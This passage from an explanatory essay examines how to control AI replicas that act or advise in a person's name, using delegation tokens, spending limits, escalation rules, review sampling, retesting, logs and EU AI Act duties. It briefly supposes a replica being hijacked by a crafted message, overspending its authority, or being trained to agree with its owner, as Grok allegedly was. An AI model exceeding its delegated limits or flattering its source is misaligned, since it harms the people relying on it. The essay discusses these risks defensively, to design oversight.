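3. She signs a third token, which refers to the other two. It states what the replica may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The supplier's system verifies the tokens before it accepts the order.

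Many agents now log in as their user, so the supplier's records would show only Irene. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. Under delegation, the access token names both the person and the agent, so the record shows from the first step that software placed the order.

Irene also has to define the limits. She would probably like to write, "Approve routine parts, but never pay a new supplier in advance." South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce alone, and a clever message might get the model to ignore her instruction. They would have a language model translate her sentence into exact rules for her to check and ordinary software to enforce. The payment system could refuse any advance payment to a company not on her list, whatever the replica had concluded.

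Limits on single orders are not enough, since a replica could approve twenty orders of $9,900. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that also checks each transaction against a limit on total spending. Suppose Irene's monthly limit is $40,000, the replica has spent $35,000, and two orders for $4,000 arrive at the same moment. If the system checks each order against the remaining $5,000, it approves both and overspends by $3,000. To prevent this, the protocol reserves the money for one order before it checks the other, then issues a single-use credential. Google, Visa, and OpenAI (with the payments company Stripe) have also published protocols for purchases by agents.

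This is the strongest control for replicas that act. It would show the supplier where the order came from. It would also contain a hijacked replica, which would hold genuine tokens but could not exceed their limits and would lose them once Irene withdrew permission. The Arup employee made the bank transfers with his own access, so this control would have stopped that fraud only if the transfers themselves had required the finance chief's signed approval.

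But a token proves that Irene gave permission, not that she would agree with the decision. If she forgot to mention advance payment, the $8,000 order would pass every check. Digital Ray, Expert Review and Allaire's agent only give advice, so there is no transaction to check.

### Limits that send a decision to a person

Irene can also require the replica to stop and ask. Mark Thomas, an IT consultant with a digital twin of himself, spent five weeks building such rules, according to IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*. His twin may make only specified decisions and must pass anything beyond a certain threshold to a human. He still does not think such twins are ready to deal directly with clients or employees.

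Money is often a poor threshold for referring a decision to people, though it is the obvious one. Irene objected to the $8,000 part for reasons unrelated to its price. Better triggers would include a new supplier, an unusual payment term, a question unlike any in the replica's records, or an irreversible result. Under the last of these, a decision to withhold Karl's ventilator would always go to people.

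Too many triggers defeat the purpose, because people may start approving requests without reading them, a problem South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". They suggest fixed rules for common cases and questions only for rare or sensitive ones. But the system then has to recognise a sensitive case, and a replica that never learned why Irene dislikes prepayment may not flag a prepayment as unusual.

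### What human review catches

Suppose a replica makes 1,000 decisions a month, and its source person would have decided 150 of them differently. A reviewer who checks a random 5% sees 50 decisions and can expect to find 7 or 8 of the 150, leaving about 140 uncorrected. The reviewer can use the sample to estimate the error rate, but only roughly, because the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 5% to 25%.

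The reviewer could instead check the 200 decisions in which the replica was least confident. If these contain 60% of the disagreements, the reviewer would find 90 of the 150. That is a much better use of time, but the other 60 are in decisions where the replica was fairly confident, and this method will miss disagreements like these every month. A sensible deployer would also check a random sample of the other 800 decisions.

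These figures assume that reviewers notice every disagreement shown to them. Nobody seems to have published how many of a replica's errors reviewers catch. The closest recent evidence is the 2025 study by Sim and colleagues, in which participants accepted nine of the 19 recommendations that contradicted their own choices. If reviewers accepted the replica's errors at the same rate, they would correct about 47 of the 90 and leave 103 of the original 150 uncorrected. The comparison is loose because those participants were deciding about their own care.

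Andersson and Elmqvist cite earlier experiments in which people tended to accept AI recommendations uncritically, even when the recommendations came with explanations and confidence scores. Making people think before they accept an answer can help, but Andersson and Elmqvist doubt it will help as much with replicas, because an engineer who questions Irene's replica may feel that he is questioning Irene.

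The safest procedure is for the reviewer to decide before seeing the replica's answer. This takes a lot of work, since the reviewer has to make 200 decisions from scratch.

### Why agreement does not make a decision right

Even a perfect review of this kind only makes the replica more like its source. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions has one right answer, yes or no, and the results are as follows.

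| | Source person right | Source person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replica right | 780 | 30 |
| Replica wrong | 120 | 70 |

The replica is wrong 190 times and the source person 100 times. Reversing the replica's decision in all 150 disagreements would reduce its errors to 100, although it would spoil 30 good decisions. The 70 errors they share would remain, because they don't appear as disagreements. If the source person is also the reviewer, she will approve all 70, believing they are correct.

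Irene's distrust of young suppliers belongs in that last cell. To detect it, the firm would need a reviewer who does not share her bias, or evidence of how her decisions turned out. Since a refused supplier cannot prove itself, the firm might have to place a few small orders with suppliers Irene would have turned down and check the results.

For questions of value, such as whether Karl would want a ventilator, the person's own answer may be the only right one, in which case the agent should match it.

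### Testing before use, and again later

The test suggested for Wen's skill would suit most replicas. It holds back some of her decisions and compares the skill with an ordinary agent. The test should include the kinds of question the replica will face at work, and compare the replica's score with how often the person gives the same answer when asked again.

Bonagiri and colleagues add that a replica can predict well and still be wrong about the person. A clinic's model might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments but attribute this to low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport. The prediction would pass an accuracy test, but a therapist who believed the explanation would treat the wrong problem. A test should therefore also change the circumstances, for example by giving the patient a lift or the supplier a bank guarantee, and check whether the prediction changes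 as it should.

Retesting a replica requires new decisions that the person makes without seeing its answers, because company records may consist mostly of the replica's own decisions. A hundred such decisions would be enough to detect a large change, but a fall in agreement from 85% to 80% could go unnoticed, because chance alone can move the result by about 7 points.

An agent should be retested immediately when its language model is updated, the person's job changes, or there is a sign that the person has changed their mind. Singer's move away from preference utilitarianism would count as a change of mind. Dalio could do all of this testing in an afternoon each quarter. Wen's former employer would need her to take part, and no one can test the agent based on Zhang this way.

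### Retirement

A replica that nobody can retest should at least have an end date. Bonagiri and colleagues want the people being replicated to be able to pause, narrow or deactivate their replicas, and want deployers to retire a replica once it is out of date, unsafe or unwanted. An expiry date in the delegation token would make retirement automatic, because the replica would lose its authority unless somebody renewed the token.

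Retirement would be most useful for Wen's skill, which could otherwise keep rejecting code for years after both she and the payment system had changed. It is least effective for anything already public. For example, the creator of Zhang Xuefeng.skill could delete the original, but not the copies on other people's computers.

Deleting everything can also destroy evidence. If a rejected supplier complains a year later, the firm needs to know which version of Irene's replica refused the order. It could switch the replica off and keep a locked copy for disputes, though Irene may reasonably dislike the copy being kept.

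### Logs, objections and outside review

A log can show who did what, provided it records the person, the replica and the approver separately. For the $8,000 part, it might read:

- 09:14: Irene's replica, version 6, recommends approval and cites the written policy. It finds no similar past order.
- 09:20: Tom, a team leader, approves the order without opening the cited policy.
- Irene: not consulted.

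If the supplier goes bankrupt, the firm can see from the log that the replica lacked a relevant case, that Tom barely checked, and that Irene had no part in the decision. Without the log, people would probably come to believe that Irene approved it.

Bonagiri and colleagues also want a record of when an institution relied on an advisory replica's output. Such a record would help settle the imagined dispute over a contract at Circle, though it would not prevent the bad decision. A complete log of what employees ask their boss's replica would also make it tempting to spy on them, so Bonagiri and colleagues would restrict access to it.

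People also need a way to object that a replica misrepresents them or exceeded its permission, without having to prove a technical fault in the model. Otherwise, others can use the model to explain the objection away. For example, if Diego disagrees with what his clinic's model predicts, his therapist may treat the disagreement as another symptom.

But people can only object to something they know about, which is why Superhuman's opt-out failed. A young supplier that loses orders at 50 firms has no reason to suspect that all 50 use the same replica. A right to contest therefore depends on notifying the source person and, when the stakes are high, the person affected by the replica.

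In an independent review, someone with nothing to gain from a replica examines the decision to use it. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a clinic or employer can in effect experiment on people without going through an ethics board, because it does not call the work research. A reviewer of the bank's customer twins might have asked whether customers knew about them, and whether the bank would track debts as well as sales. For Grok, a reviewer with access to xAI's training records could have checked whether the company rewarded answers that agreed with Musk. Review makes most sense when an institution uses a replica on someone who did not ask for it, and would be excessive for Allaire's drafts.

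### What European law requires in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the Act but do not bind courts, an agent must also disclose the person it acts for. Conventus Law notes that the Act itself never uses the word "agent".

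Applied to replicas in the EU, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Use | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| A cloned executive's voice presents results | A label, at the latest when listeners first hear it |
| Irene's replica emails a supplier | That it is AI, and that it acts for Irene |
| Irene properly reviews and sends an email the replica drafted | None |
| Trained staff consult their boss's replica | Perhaps none, because they know it is AI |
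| Digital Ray discusses a user's savings | That it is AI, probably with reminders |
| Expert Review comments on a draft | That the comments come from AI, but not that the expert never agreed |
| Doctors consult a replica of Karl | Perhaps none to trained doctors, and none to Karl's family |

Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, sound or video, so a text-only copy of someone's judgement cannot be one. Companies must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a competent person has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check or quick approval does not count as such a check. Text on a company's internal network is not "published", so the labelling rule does not cover Wen's skill.

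Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*.

The duty of human oversight is stricter and not yet in force. It covers only high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing one must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, overrule it and stop it. Deployers must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, under the companion rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)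 postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The sensitive areas include recruitment, managing workers, credit, and life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The rules can cover advice. In the listed areas, deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, even if a human makes the final decision. The gap is advice given outside those areas or before any apparent decision. If Uber's Dara AI discourages a team from presenting a plan, nobody has made a decision, and the oversight rules would probably never apply. Similarly, a manager might privately conclude from an employee's replica that she is difficult, long before any formal appraisal.

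The transparency rules require that people be told they are talking to software, which users of Peter Singer AI and Digital Ray already know. Those users do not know how often the software agrees with Singer or Dalio, and the rules do not require anyone to find out.

### Whether ordinary law is enough

One could fairly argue that replicas need no special rules. The law has long dealt with deputies who misunderstand what their company's boss wants. Existing law covered Air Canada's chatbot and fund managers who let software pick shares, and Angwin could sue under a law much older than language models.

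Product law is also expanding. Agent Liability EU describes a new EU directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective software, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Liability also leaves the choice of controls to the company that knows the replica best. A company that expects to pay for its replica's mistakes has good reason to test the replica, limit its spending and keep logs. Detailed rules may instead lead companies to produce documents that nobody reads.

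This argument is convincing when the person harmed knows what happened and can sue, as Moffatt could. It is much weaker when the person doesn't know about the replica, as Wen and the young supplier would not, or cannot complain, as Karl could not.

Some harms also fall outside the older categories. The product directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not Irene's $900 or an expert's reputation. Agency law starts from a principal who authorised the agent. It can make Wen's employer answer to customers for her skill, but it gives Wen no say over a copy she never authorised.

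The cases support a modest addition to ordinary law more clearly than a full new regime. If Wen's employer had been required to tell her about the skill and log its decisions, she could have used existing employment and data protection law. The same two duties would help the supplier and Karl's family. They would do less about fidelity, because only the source person could tell a court whether she would have given the answers in the log.
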